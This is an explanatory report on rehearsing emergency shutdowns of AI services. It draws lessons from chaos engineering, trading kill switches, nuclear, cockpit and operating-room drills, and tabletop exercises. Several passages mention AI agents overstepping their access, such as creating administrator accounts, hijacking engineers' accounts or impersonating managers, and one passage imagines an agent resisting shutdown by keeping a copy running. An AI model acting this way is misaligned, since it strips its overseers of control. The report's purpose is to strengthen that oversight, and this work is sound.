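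All these figures assume that the result of one drill does not affect the next and that the chance of failure is the same each time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider these assumptions reasonable for some systems that face rare emergencies and return to the same state between them. They also note that the assumptions can fail, because one error can corrupt a program's internal state and cause more errors, and because difficult conditions tend to cluster. In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they find that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests.

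Shutdown drills are especially likely to repeat the same conditions. If the same engineer stops the same replica every quarter, on a weekday morning with the instructions open, the year's four drills provide little more evidence than one. The retailer whose button did not reach its second data centre could have pressed it 59 times without finding the fault if nobody ever checked whether refunds were still coming from there.

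The two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. An automated test can stop a replica 59 times in an afternoon, so the software stays the same throughout, but repeat runs under identical conditions add little to the first. Weekly drills over 14 months would bring more varied conditions, but with weekly releases they would test 59 different versions, and the early passes would be weak evidence about the version now in service. Neither series supports a claim that today's shutdown fails less than 5% of the time.

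Drills are also supposed to resemble the emergency. HSE asks for safety systems to be tested under the conditions engineers expect when the systems have to act or, where that is unsafe, for another way to reveal the faults that would appear under those conditions. For an AI service, the conditions could include heavy traffic, a missing colleague and a failed monitoring screen. Staff could also lose their own tools, because an assistant that runs on the model they are stopping will stop working partway through the procedure. A company that runs only four drills a year will find more faults by changing these conditions each time than by repeating a drill it has already passed.

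## Live failure tests in software and trading

Large internet companies deliberately break parts of their running services to test whether backups work and staff can cope. Google began doing this in 2006 through a programme called Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. These tests are the closest precedent for rehearsing an AI shutdown on the service that customers use. Trading firms must be able to stop their software at once because it can lose large sums within minutes, and European rules require them to test that ability.

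### Breaking a service on purpose

Google runs DiRT every year, for several days and across the whole company. *Weathering the Unexpected*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes how engineers disable live systems while the organisers keep key experts and managers from helping. The programme started with small tests that teams wrote for their own services and grew to include an imaginary earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. For that test, the organisers shut down a data centre in the area. Some teams avoided the outage by moving their services onto their own workstations, but an earthquake would have cut off the headquarters as well, so the organisers disconnected it. The login systems then failed in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their workstations.

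Other failures had more to do with people. The software for approving internal requests moved to another site successfully, but everyone who could approve anything was in Mountain View, including the only people who could change the list of approvers. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, but the line could hold only 40 callers. A tabletop exercise might have exposed the missing approvers, but the limit on callers would probably have been discovered only when people dialled in.

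Netflix tests more often and mostly automatically. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that picks servers at random and switches them off while customers are using the service. It ran during office hours on weekdays so that engineers could respond quickly. Once a month, Netflix also held a "Chaos Kong" exercise, in which engineers treated one of its three cloud regions as lost and sent that region's users to the other two. Amazon owns the data centres and Netflix could not switch off a whole region, so the exercise tested moving users without an actual regional failure.

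Netflix also made these moves much faster by keeping spare servers on standby, as *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat* explains. In a conference talk with the same title, Ramanujam said Netflix could move all of its more than 100 million users in under seven minutes. *Availability, Latency, and Cost* (Blohowiak, 2018) reports that such a move once involved vice-presidents but became a routine that usually ended with a short "all is well" email. This suggests that a reliable, familiar procedure can shorten the decision as well as the technical work. The effect would probably be weaker for an AI shutdown, because an AI company's customers lose the model they chose, while Netflix's users keep watching the same films after a move.

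### A single test, step by step

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of Netflix's bookmarks service, which records where each viewer stopped watching.

1. **Hypothesis.** If bookmarks fail, people can still watch videos, although they may have to find their place again.
2. **Limit on the damage.** The test software picks 1% of users at random to lose bookmarks and another 1% as a control group. It sends each group to its own small set of servers. All tests running at the same time may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region.
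3. **Abort condition.** The software stops the test early if the affected users have far more trouble starting videos. Netflix's normal monitoring data is about five minutes old, so a separate program reports successes and failures every second.
4. **Observation.** Engineers compare the two groups' video starts and errors, along with the load on their servers. The control group matters because an unrelated problem on the same evening would affect both groups.
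5. **Repair.** The software restores bookmarks, sends users back to the normal servers and analyses the results. Engineers then fix any weakness.

*Chaos Engineering* (2024), a literature review, lists automatic abort thresholds, limits on damage and procedures for returning to normal among the main functions of live failure testing.

An AI company could run a similar test by withdrawing a model from 1% of its customers. Its hypothesis would need two parts, for example that the model answers none of these customers after two minutes, and that an older model successfully handles at least 99% of their requests. The organisers should abort the test and restore the model only if the second part fails and customers get errors. If the withdrawn model keeps answering, customers have lost nothing, so engineers should leave the test running until they find how requests are still reaching it.

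Random samples are good for measuring an average but poor for finding a single connection that bypasses the switch. If one customer has such a connection, a random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including that customer. After 50 tests, the chance of having included them is about 40% (1 − 0.99^50). If the company instead divides its customers into 100 fixed groups and tests each in turn, it is certain to reach that customer within 100 tests, or just under a year at two tests a week.

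### Meta's lost tools

On 4 October 2021, Facebook (now Meta) had an outage of about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). Facebook (2021) traced it to routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that links its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity cut all its connections, and a bug kept a checking tool from blocking the command.

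An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites held the servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook on the internet. Each site was set to stop advertising its address if it lost contact with the data centres, since this normally meant the site had a bad connection. With the whole backbone down, every site stopped advertising at the same time. The servers still worked, but nobody could reach them. An AI company could make the same mistake by having each data centre stop its models whenever it loses contact with a central monitor. A fault in the monitor would then stop the models everywhere.

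The engineers could not reach the data centres remotely by their usual route or through the separate network meant for emergencies. Many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages had also failed. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where strict security slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to change. Krebs on Security (2021) relayed a report that employees' badges no longer opened doors. Facebook's account mentions only the time needed to activate secure access procedures.

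Facebook had long run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline, and it credits them with a safe restart. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and bringing everything back at once could have caused new crashes, but staff had practised raising the load gradually. They had never practised losing the backbone, so the drills did little to help during the hours when engineers were trying to get in. Drills can reveal this kind of fault, but only if the organisers choose a failure large enough to disable the recovery tools too. Years earlier, Google had run a drill in which an imaginary earthquake locked staff out of their workstations.

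The means of shutting down an AI system must not depend on that system, or on anything it can damage. A company breaks this rule if its engineers rely on an assistant that runs on the model being shut down, or if agents can gain control of the accounts that engineers need for the shutdown. The second danger is realistic, because the agents at OpenAI had created administrator accounts before responders stopped them.

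Facebook's separate emergency network failed along with its main one, so having such a network is not enough without testing it. Drill organisers can do this by disabling the engineers' usual login, chat and AI tools just before ordering the shutdown. Every additional way in also gives attackers an opportunity, and Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. The trade-off is easier for an emergency credential that can stop the model but cannot start, copy or change it, because someone who steals it can cause an outage but little else.

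### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it could not quickly stop its software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. A technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once activated an abandoned feature called Power Peg. The flag started the new code on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg was supposed to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that triggered this stop and had not retested the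 feature. While processing 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market, and about 4 million trades went through in 45 minutes.

Knight had a chance to notice the problem before trading opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the 9:30 opening, senior staff saw a large volume of unwanted shares building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders.

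Knight had no procedure for halting the router, the program that sent the orders, and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. If their default had been to stop, they would have disconnected the router first and could have tried the mistaken repair without making another trade. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

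Testing the existing controls would not have prevented this. In 2011, Knight's staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The formula for failure on demand likewise assumes there is a switch to test. A test on a replica might also have passed, because engineers would probably have installed the correct code on every server. The missing copy was a fault in the live system, and Knight could have found it by comparing the code on all eight servers.

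A drill can also cause losses of its own. After a weekend disaster recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made narrow fixes, including adding an item to the recovery checklist, but did not ask more broadly whether it could prevent mistaken orders. An after-action report on an AI drill can fail in the same way if it records only the one setting that went wrong.

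### Kill functions and circuit breakers

The United States already had a rule against this kind of accident. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate five months before the accident, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). A signed certificate is therefore poor evidence that a stop will work unless someone has tested the stop.

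The European Union's rules are more specific about stopping. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm could not stop the faulty part without stopping everything else, much as Anthropic could not cut off only foreign nationals in June.

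The regulation also covers several other parts of a stop:

| Part of the stop | What EU trading firms must do |
|---|---|
| Notice | Generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the event |
| Decide | Keep compliance staff in contact at all times with people who can use the kill function; periodically test how staff reach each other outside trading hours |
| Carry out | Test each year that the controls, including the kill function, withstand heavy traffic, using twice the highest volumes of the past six months |
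| Restore | Review and test business continuity plans each year, including arrangements for shutting down and resuming trading |

In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which calls it good practice to consider retesting after a change to kill-switch logic. ESMA also expects firms that outsource their trading algorithms to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. The same principle would let a business that rents an AI agent stop it without waiting for the developer.

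The EU's yearly stress tests must not affect live trading, whereas Basiri and colleagues argue for testing on the live service because no copy reproduces it fully. Both positions make sense for their industries, because a failed Netflix test interrupts what some viewers are watching, while a failed trading test can move prices for people who never agreed to take part. An AI company can test a chatbot live, as Netflix does, if the chatbot has a good fallback, but it should test an agent that makes payments only on test accounts.

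The EU regulation requires a trading firm's system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's trades averaged about 1,500 a second, so a limit of 10,000 would have stopped them in about seven seconds. But a large broker might reach such a limit on an ordinary busy day. ESMA's briefing describes a more precise check, which compares the total of the small orders an algorithm sends with the customer's original order. Any excess is a mistake, however busy the market is. The retailer whose agent refunded goods nobody had returned could have used the same idea by blocking any refund without a matching return.

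Exchanges have circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves too far too quickly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017, text on Better Regulation), the companion regulation for trading venues, requires them to have mechanisms to manage volatility and to be able to suspend a member or cancel its orders themselves. A firm that has lost control of its software therefore has a second way to stop. PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers* reports that ESMA has since drafted more detailed standards for setting the breakers, which take account of factors such as a share's volatility and how easily it trades.

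A price-based breaker would have stopped only part of Knight's trading. The SEC counted 37 stocks, out of 154, in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made over half of the trades. A breaker set at 10% would have paused trading in those 37 stocks for everyone, including Knight, and probably missed most of the others. Breakers depend on a number that changes with the danger. An AI company can count refunds or deleted files, but it has no equivalent number for whether a conversation is helping somebody make a weapon.

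### What carries over to hosted models

Developers that host their own models can borrow the practice of testing in stages, with an older model taking over each time, since each stage reveals different faults.

| Stage | Faults it can reveal | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts in every region | A data centre that still accepts revoked keys | Real customers' software |
| 1% of customers for ten minutes | Customers' programs that do not work with the older model | Whether the older model can carry a heavy load |
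| One region for an hour | Too little computing capacity for the older model | Controls that all regions share |
| Everything at once, on a replica | Shutdown tools that fail when they have to stop thousands of servers | Resellers, and faults that exist only in the live system |

Passing the early stages is weak evidence that the later ones will succeed. If the older model can handle only 20% of normal traffic, tests on 1% and 5% of customers will go smoothly, but a full shutdown will leave 80% of requests unanswered. Netflix deals with this by paying for spare capacity. When one of three equally busy regions fails, each of the other two has to carry 50% more traffic. With four regions, as Netflix had at the time of Lynch's (2025) talk *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts*, each remaining region has to carry only a third more. Chips for running AI models are expensive,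 so a developer may prefer to unload the dangerous model and reuse its chips for the older one. It then has to measure how long the older model takes to load, because customers have no service in the meantime.

Netflix's practice of moving users between regions is also a poor guide to shutting down an AI model. It works when the fault is confined to the region users leave, but a dangerous model is dangerous in every region that runs it, so moving users would only give them another copy. In a real emergency, a company may also have no time to shut down in stages, so it should practise the complete stop on a replica even if it never tries one on live customers.

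Agents are the hardest case because stopping them does not undo what they have already done in other people's systems. Similarly, a kill function in trading cancels waiting orders but does not reverse completed trades. When Knight's router stopped, the firm was left with billions of dollars in unwanted positions, which caused its $460 million loss. Suppose staff stop an agent after it has wrongly paid 100 invoices, and 40 of the payments are still waiting at the bank. A quick call may stop those 40, but the company has to ask the other 60 recipients to return the money.

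EU trading rules suggest how to rehearse that work. Firms must compare their records with those of their exchanges and brokers, in real time where those parties supply the information that way. After stopping a test agent, staff could likewise check their records against the bank's list of payments and the mail server's list of sent messages, rather than rely on the agent's log, which may omit some actions. If the organisers plant an action that is missing from the log, they can also time how long the other party takes to reverse it.

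## Crew drills in reactors, cockpits and operating rooms

Software companies and trading firms mainly test whether their equipment works. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals have also spent decades drilling the people who respond to emergencies. Researchers have measured how well some of these drills prepare people for unexpected events.

### The reactor trip

A nuclear reactor produces heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atom split others. Control rods stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type in the United States, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. If enough sensors show that pressure, temperature or power has passed a set limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets and the rods drop within seconds. Engineers call this a trip or a scram. The rods also drop in a power cut, whereas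 a data centre's backup generators would keep an AI model running.

Operators have stop authority and can also trip the reactor by hand from the control room.

A reactor trip ends the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power, so the core needs cooling long afterwards. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor tripped within seconds of the first fault, yet about half of the core melted. A relief valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water. An indicator light went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and operators took this to mean that it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling because a misleading reading on another instrument made them think there was too much water. An AI shutdown drill that ends when the model stops answering would likewise miss problems that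 continue after shutdown, such as payments an agent has already scheduled.

The NRC licenses control-room operators individually. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, partly in a simulator that copies the control room. To keep the licence, they must pass another operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed halving the number of training sessions and tests that inspectors sample, because inspections had not found performance problems in this area. The commission approved a narrower inspection, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

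Operators have some reason to hesitate before a manual trip. The NRC counts both manual and automatic unplanned trips, and more than three in about a year of normal operation can bring extra oversight. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) reports that some industry representatives warned this could discourage operators from tripping a reactor when they should. The agency tried an alternative for six months but kept the original count, partly because the alternative would probably have missed some trips. An AI company that counts every shutdown against the team would create the same pressure. It could reduce that pressure by also counting the alarms that should have led to a shutdown but did not.

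Reactors have tripped about half as often each year since 2020 as they did in the first five years of the current oversight system, which began in 2000. Operators therefore get less practice from real trips and depend more on the simulator.

### Counting success in nuclear drills

US plants must hold a large emergency exercise every two years. NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff, and FEMA evaluates the state and local authorities. The inspectors concentrate on decisions and messages. Staff have to classify the emergency on a four-level scale, notify the authorities, and recommend measures to protect the public, such as evacuation. Each of these tasks counts as one opportunity in the NRC's drill performance indicator:

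*indicator = 100 × (opportunities handled accurately and on time) / (all opportunities)*

The calculation covers the previous eight quarters. *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency* (2019), from the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, quotes the rule that plants must count at least their real emergency declarations and evaluated exercises. They may also count other drills that they formally assess. Two more indicators cover who takes part and whether the emergency facilities are ready.

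| Indicator | What the plant reports | More oversight | Required NRC action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill performance | Share of opportunities handled accurately and on time over eight quarters | Below 90% | Below 70% |
| Participation | Share of key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event over eight quarters | Below 80% | Below 60% |
| Facilities and equipment | Failures in a quarter that blocked an essential emergency task for over 168 hours, with no substitute | One or more | Three or more |

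The participation indicator exists because a plant could otherwise send the same few people to every exercise. The NRC worried that they might go through numerous "dress rehearsals" before the exercise that counted. An AI company can make the same mistake. If 20 engineers take turns on call but the same four attend every shutdown drill, a perfect record is weak evidence of how the other 16 would perform, and one of those 16 will be on duty 80% of the time.

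The 90% threshold comes from an analysis of exercises between 1994 and 1997. NRC staff assumed that each exercise contained ten opportunities and counted each one as a success unless inspectors had reported a problem. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of about 96%. They estimated normal variation at 9.7 percentage points, subtracted it from the success rate and rounded the result up to 90%. The agency concedes that the method was not rigorous.

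The threshold is lenient. NRC staff expected a plant with one reactor to have about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over the two years that count toward its score. An average plant would fail four or five of them, but a plant can fail 12 and still score 90%. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of an average plant's score is only about 1.7 percentage points, and a plant with a long-run error rate of 8%, more than twice the average, would still pass about 84% of the time.

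Plants can also raise their score by holding more drills. A plant that fails 15 of 120 opportunities scores 87.5%, but 30 more successes bring it to 90%. The NRC considered limiting the number that count and decided against it, since extra practice is what a weak plant needs. This is sensible if the extra drills are as hard as the earlier ones. An AI company that copies the indicator should decide which drills count before it knows their results.

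Plants now score so well on drills that the indicator hardly distinguishes between them. According to NRC staff, every indicator that fell below the NRC's top band from 2015 to 2024 involved a disturbance in a plant's operation, so no plant's drill performance fell below 90%. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in the highest overall category for 2025 and five were in the next one. The overall category also reflects inspection findings and other indicators, so the five did not necessarily do badly in drills. Ten years of passes are good evidence that crews can handle the kinds of drill they get, but much weaker evidence that they could handle an accident unlike any of those drills.

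An AI company would have far less data. Four drills a year with four scored tasks each would give it 16 results, so one failure would lower the score to 94% and a second to 87.5%. With so few results, the company would learn more from reading the account of each failure than from tracking the percentage.

### What goes wrong in evaluated exercises

The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), a set of instructions for inspectors that took effect on 1 July 2026, identifies several ways an exercise can fail. Staff may classify the emergency wrongly or notify the authorities late. Controllers, who run the scenario, may hide a weakness by prompting the players. The plant must tell outside authorities the emergency level within 15 minutes of declaring it, and inspectors treat a delay caused by an outdated phone list as a possible violation because the plant could have prevented it.

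A separate limit gives the crew 15 minutes to declare an emergency, starting when instruments show that the threshold has been passed. A hesitant crew therefore cannot gain time by delaying the declaration, as staff could under Microsoft's 60-minute target for AI incidents.

Inspectors also evaluate how well the plant finds its own mistakes. They must keep their observations to themselves until the plant has finished its critique and senior managers have reviewed it. They then compare the critique with their own observations. If the plant missed a weakness that inspectors saw, the poor critique may itself become a finding. An AI company could ask an outside observer to do the same after a shutdown drill. If the observer mentioned a data centre that staff had forgotten in the first debriefing, the company couldn't tell whether the staff would have noticed it themselves.

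To judge whether a plant has fixed an earlier weakness, inspectors look for patterns across drills and real events, since a single success may be the work of one well-drilled team. They may seek a repeat exercise if the plant recently used much of the same scenario to train the same people. To catch such problems early, inspectors spend 10 to 12 hours reviewing the scenario beforehand, under the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026). They check that it gives staff a real chance to show the key skills.

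Some results become public. After a 2026 exercise involving Pennsylvania and Maryland, FEMA planned to hold a public meeting, give the NRC an evaluation within 90 days and release a public report after about 120 days, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2026).

Outside inspection of nuclear plants is becoming less frequent. On 25 March 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for changes that, together with earlier and related ones, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Inspectors will now evaluate plants' ordinary drills every two years instead of every year, while the large exercise keeps its two-year cycle. The NRC points to 25 years of improving performance. That is a fair argument for plants with a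 long record of inspected drills, which AI companies lack.

Plants also rehearse against an opponent in force-on-force exercises, where a mock attacking team tries to reach vital equipment while the guards try to stop it. US law requires such an exercise at least every three years. The NRC has run the exercises and supplied the attackers, but Morgan Lewis reports that after the current cycle the agency will instead observe an exercise run by the plant. A plant that chooses its own attackers has some incentive to choose weak ones, so the NRC's review will matter more. These exercises are a useful model for AI incidents in which an agent or intruder resists the shutdown. One team could play the agent on a replica of the system and try to keep a copy running while another team tries to stop it.

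### Pilots who know what is coming

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, usually in a standard form that they know beforehand. In 2013, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether this skill carries over to unexpected emergencies. Eighteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator faced an aerodynamic stall (a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during take-off. The pilots responded correctly and similarly to one another when the events were presented as in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly.

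The pilots knew the techniques, so their difficulty was mostly recognising when to use them. Casner and colleagues concluded that standard training may produce memorised responses tied to the training situation. The experiment was small, but it had the advantage of testing the same pilots on both versions.

In 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled unexpectedly and crashed near Buffalo, New York. The crew had responded to the stall by pulling back on the controls, which makes a stall worse, and had overridden the automatic system that was pushing the nose down. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* cites the crash as evidence that training cannot cover every situation pilots meet. But stalls were a standard part of pilot training, so the crash also shows that people can mishandle an emergency covered in training.

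Startle may explain part of the difficulty. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who startled more strongly during simulated events were slower on a second, listening task. The pattern disappeared in a comparison of whole scenarios, probably because the scenarios also differed in workload and other ways. Startle probably affects engineers at an AI company less, because an alert on a screen is less startling than a shaking aircraft. The more relevant problem for them is failing to recognise an unexpected event.

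Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a possible remedy in 2018. Twenty pilots practised handling aircraft control problems in a simulator. Ten practised in a predictable order, while the other ten met varied problems without knowing what came next. The second group did better in a later test with an unexpected problem. The groups did not differ significantly in the control tests, but with only ten pilots in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest disadvantage of unpredictable practice. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* also recommends varied, unexpected scenarios.

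These results suggest that a team's time in an announced shutdown drill is roughly its best, and that the team may be much slower in an emergency. A company can measure the difference by copying Casner's design. It would give engineers an announced alert about an agent that is copying customer data, then some weeks later a comparable alert without warning during an ordinary shift. If they order the stop after six minutes in the first drill and 50 in the second, they know how to stop the agent but are slow to recognise that they should, so more practice at shutting it down would not help much.

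Even a no-notice drill can become predictable. If every surprise alert requires a shutdown, staff learn to shut down whenever an alert looks like a drill. Some alerts should therefore have a harmless explanation that staff can verify, and some should require only a partial restriction.

### Checklists for crises in the operating room

Some emergencies that operating-room teams must treat within minutes are ones they seldom see, such as a severe allergic reaction under anaesthesia. In 2013, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues tested whether written checklists help. Seventeen teams from three hospitals managed 106 simulated crises. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Every team did better with checklists, and overall the teams missed 6% of life-saving steps with them and 23% without.

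The difference grows when a procedure works only if every step is completed. If an AI shutdown had ten essential steps and staff missed each one independently at the rates in the trial, they would complete all ten 54% of the time with a checklist and 7% without. These figures are only illustrative, because real mistakes tend to cluster. But even with a checklist, nearly half of the attempts would miss a step, so someone has to confirm that the system has stopped.

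In a 2021 trial by Eric Dryver and colleagues, 41 teams in four emergency departments handled simulated crises during their normal shifts. Teams gave a median of 86% of the necessary treatments with a checklist on a screen and 39% without one. The checklist was already in view, whereas in a real emergency somebody has to remember that it exists and open it. A shutdown drill should therefore begin with the instructions wherever staff normally keep them, and the organisers should record how long staff take to find them.

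The evidence from real patients is less encouraging, although the best-known large study concerns a different kind of checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined 101 Ontario hospitals before and after they adopted a routine safety checklist used at every operation. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. A crisis checklist has more potential to help because it is for rare emergencies, when people forget steps. But the Ontario result shows that hospitals can introduce a checklist everywhere and see little clear benefit. An AI company should check that it has shutdown instructions and that staff use them in surprise drills.

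### What AI companies would have to build

These fields have four advantages that AI companies mostly lack.

| | Reactors | Airline cockpits | Operating rooms | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure types | Decades of accidents and near misses | Decades of accident investigations | A well-understood set of medical crises | Few published incidents, with systems that change every few months |
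| Faithful simulators | Copies of the plant's control room | Full-motion copies of the cockpit | Mannequins and real equipment | Replicas, usually without real customers or resellers |
| Licensed crews | Individual licences and yearly tests | Licences and regular simulator checks | Licensed professionals, but often no test as a team | No licence for the people who order a stop |
| Outside evaluator | NRC and FEMA | Aviation authorities and approved examiners | Varies by hospital and country | No established equivalent for shutdown drills |

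The lack of licences is the easiest to make up for. A company can require on-call staff to have stopped a replica in the past year, including at least once in an unannounced drill. It can also hire an outside evaluator, though one it pays and can dismiss is less independent than the NRC. Developers could build a list of known failures by sharing after-action reports, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker.

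A faithful simulator is harder to build for AI emergencies because much of what happens in them takes place in other people's systems. Records of real incidents can supply part of it. OpenAI, for instance, could replay the alerts of 27 June to engineers who were not involved, at the original pace and among ordinary messages, and see whether they stop the run. The engineers would probably know what happened by now, so the details would have to change.

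### Whether AI emergencies are too new to rehearse

These drills depend on knowing roughly what may go wrong. Pilots have trained for engine failures for generations, but the next serious AI incident may involve an ability that no model had when the company wrote its scenarios. Drills could even do harm if they teach staff to expect a repeat of past emergencies. The experiments with pilots support this worry, since predictable training failed to carry over even to events the pilots had practised.

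The usual reply is that much of a shutdown is the same whatever the cause. Someone has to reach the person with stop authority, that person has to give a clear order, and engineers have to operate controls and check the result. An outdated phone list will delay the response whether the emergency is a stolen model or a runaway agent. The NRC's drill indicator rests on a similar idea, because it scores classification, notification and recommendations in every kind of scenario.

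Nuclear engineers took this reasoning further after Three Mile Island. Many earlier emergency procedures required operators to identify the accident before they could choose the right instructions. The industry added procedures based on symptoms, which operators can use to keep certain conditions safe and protect the core while they try to diagnose the fault. Operators check, for example, that the chain reaction has stopped and that the core has enough cooling.

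A comparable procedure for an AI service might have staff check whether they still control every administrator account, whether they can account for every running copy of the model, and whether its actions on outside systems have stopped. If any answer is no or unknown, staff take the next containment step while others investigate. These checks would have applied to OpenAI's break-in, to an agent that sends false refunds and probably to many incidents nobody has imagined. They would not catch a model that gives dangerous advice in ordinary conversations while every account and copy is under control, so that danger needs its own trigger.

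The reply is therefore more convincing about carrying out and confirming a stop than about noticing the danger and deciding to act. Practicing only with phones and switches would not have corrected OpenAI's misreading of the 27 June alert. Varied drills may help, as they helped Landman's pilots, but those pilots still faced a problem that resembled their training. Nobody has shown that the benefit extends to a completely new kind of emergency.

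In a new kind of emergency, AI agents can also interfere with parts of the shutdown that drills treat as fixed. They might take over engineers' accounts and impersonate a manager who tells the engineers to wait. Organisers can include such possibilities in a drill once somebody has thought of them, and a mock opponent who is free to improvise may find others.

A company can test how much its shutdown procedure depends on the cause of the emergency by running three surprise drills that require the same shutdown but involve different dangers. These might be an agent making payments, a stolen copy of the model, and a customer extracting dangerous biological information from the model. If staff take about ten minutes to carry out the shutdown each time, that part of the procedure works regardless of the cause. If the time they take to decide ranges from five minutes to three hours, the company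 should focus its next drills on ambiguous alerts and clearer triggers.

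## Tabletop exercises on AI emergencies and what they can show

Almost every published rehearsal for an AI emergency has been a tabletop exercise. These discussions can expose gaps in a plan, but it is less clear whether they make people better at handling a real emergency. Most of the research on that question comes from hospitals and public health agencies, which have used tabletop exercises much longer than AI companies.

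### How a tabletop exercise runs

The organisers first choose objectives, which determine who has to attend. If the objective is to find out who can order a shutdown on a Friday night and what that person would need to know, the organisers know to invite the on-call engineer, an executive and someone from the cloud provider. An objective like "test our readiness for an AI incident" is too vague to guide that choice. The organisers then write a scenario and a list of messages, which emergency planners call injects, to change the scenario at set times.

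A facilitator reads out the opening situation, asks questions and introduces new developments, called injects, while observers take notes without joining in. The participants usually finish with a short debriefing, and the organisers then write an after-action report. The table shows the injects for a two-hour exercise at a fictional company whose AI agent handles customers' files.

| Minute in the room | Time in the story | New information | Question |
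|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday, 18:00 | An alert shows the agent reading files that have nothing to do with its task | Who sees this, and whom do they tell? |
| 30 | Friday, 19:30 | An engineer thinks it is a colleague's test, but the colleague does not answer | Does the agent keep running? |
| 60 | Friday, 22:00 | A hospital asks whether its patients' records are safe | Who may order a stop, and what does the hospital use in the meantime? |
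| 90 | Saturday, 03:00 | The screen reads "disabled", but one customer still gets replies | How would you find the remaining copy? |

The inject at minute 30 recreates the problem OpenAI staff faced with the alert on 27 June, when they had an innocent explanation but no proof that it was right. The last inject makes the group discuss confirming the shutdown, which is easy to skip once somebody has said "we shut it down".

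This scenario compresses nine hours into 90 minutes. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) explains that compressing time lets a group consider several parts of its response in one session, and that organisers usually keep the pressure low so that people can learn. But the compressed exercise doesn't measure how long it takes to stop the system, or reveal practical problems such as a contact number for the cloud provider that reaches a sales office after it has closed.

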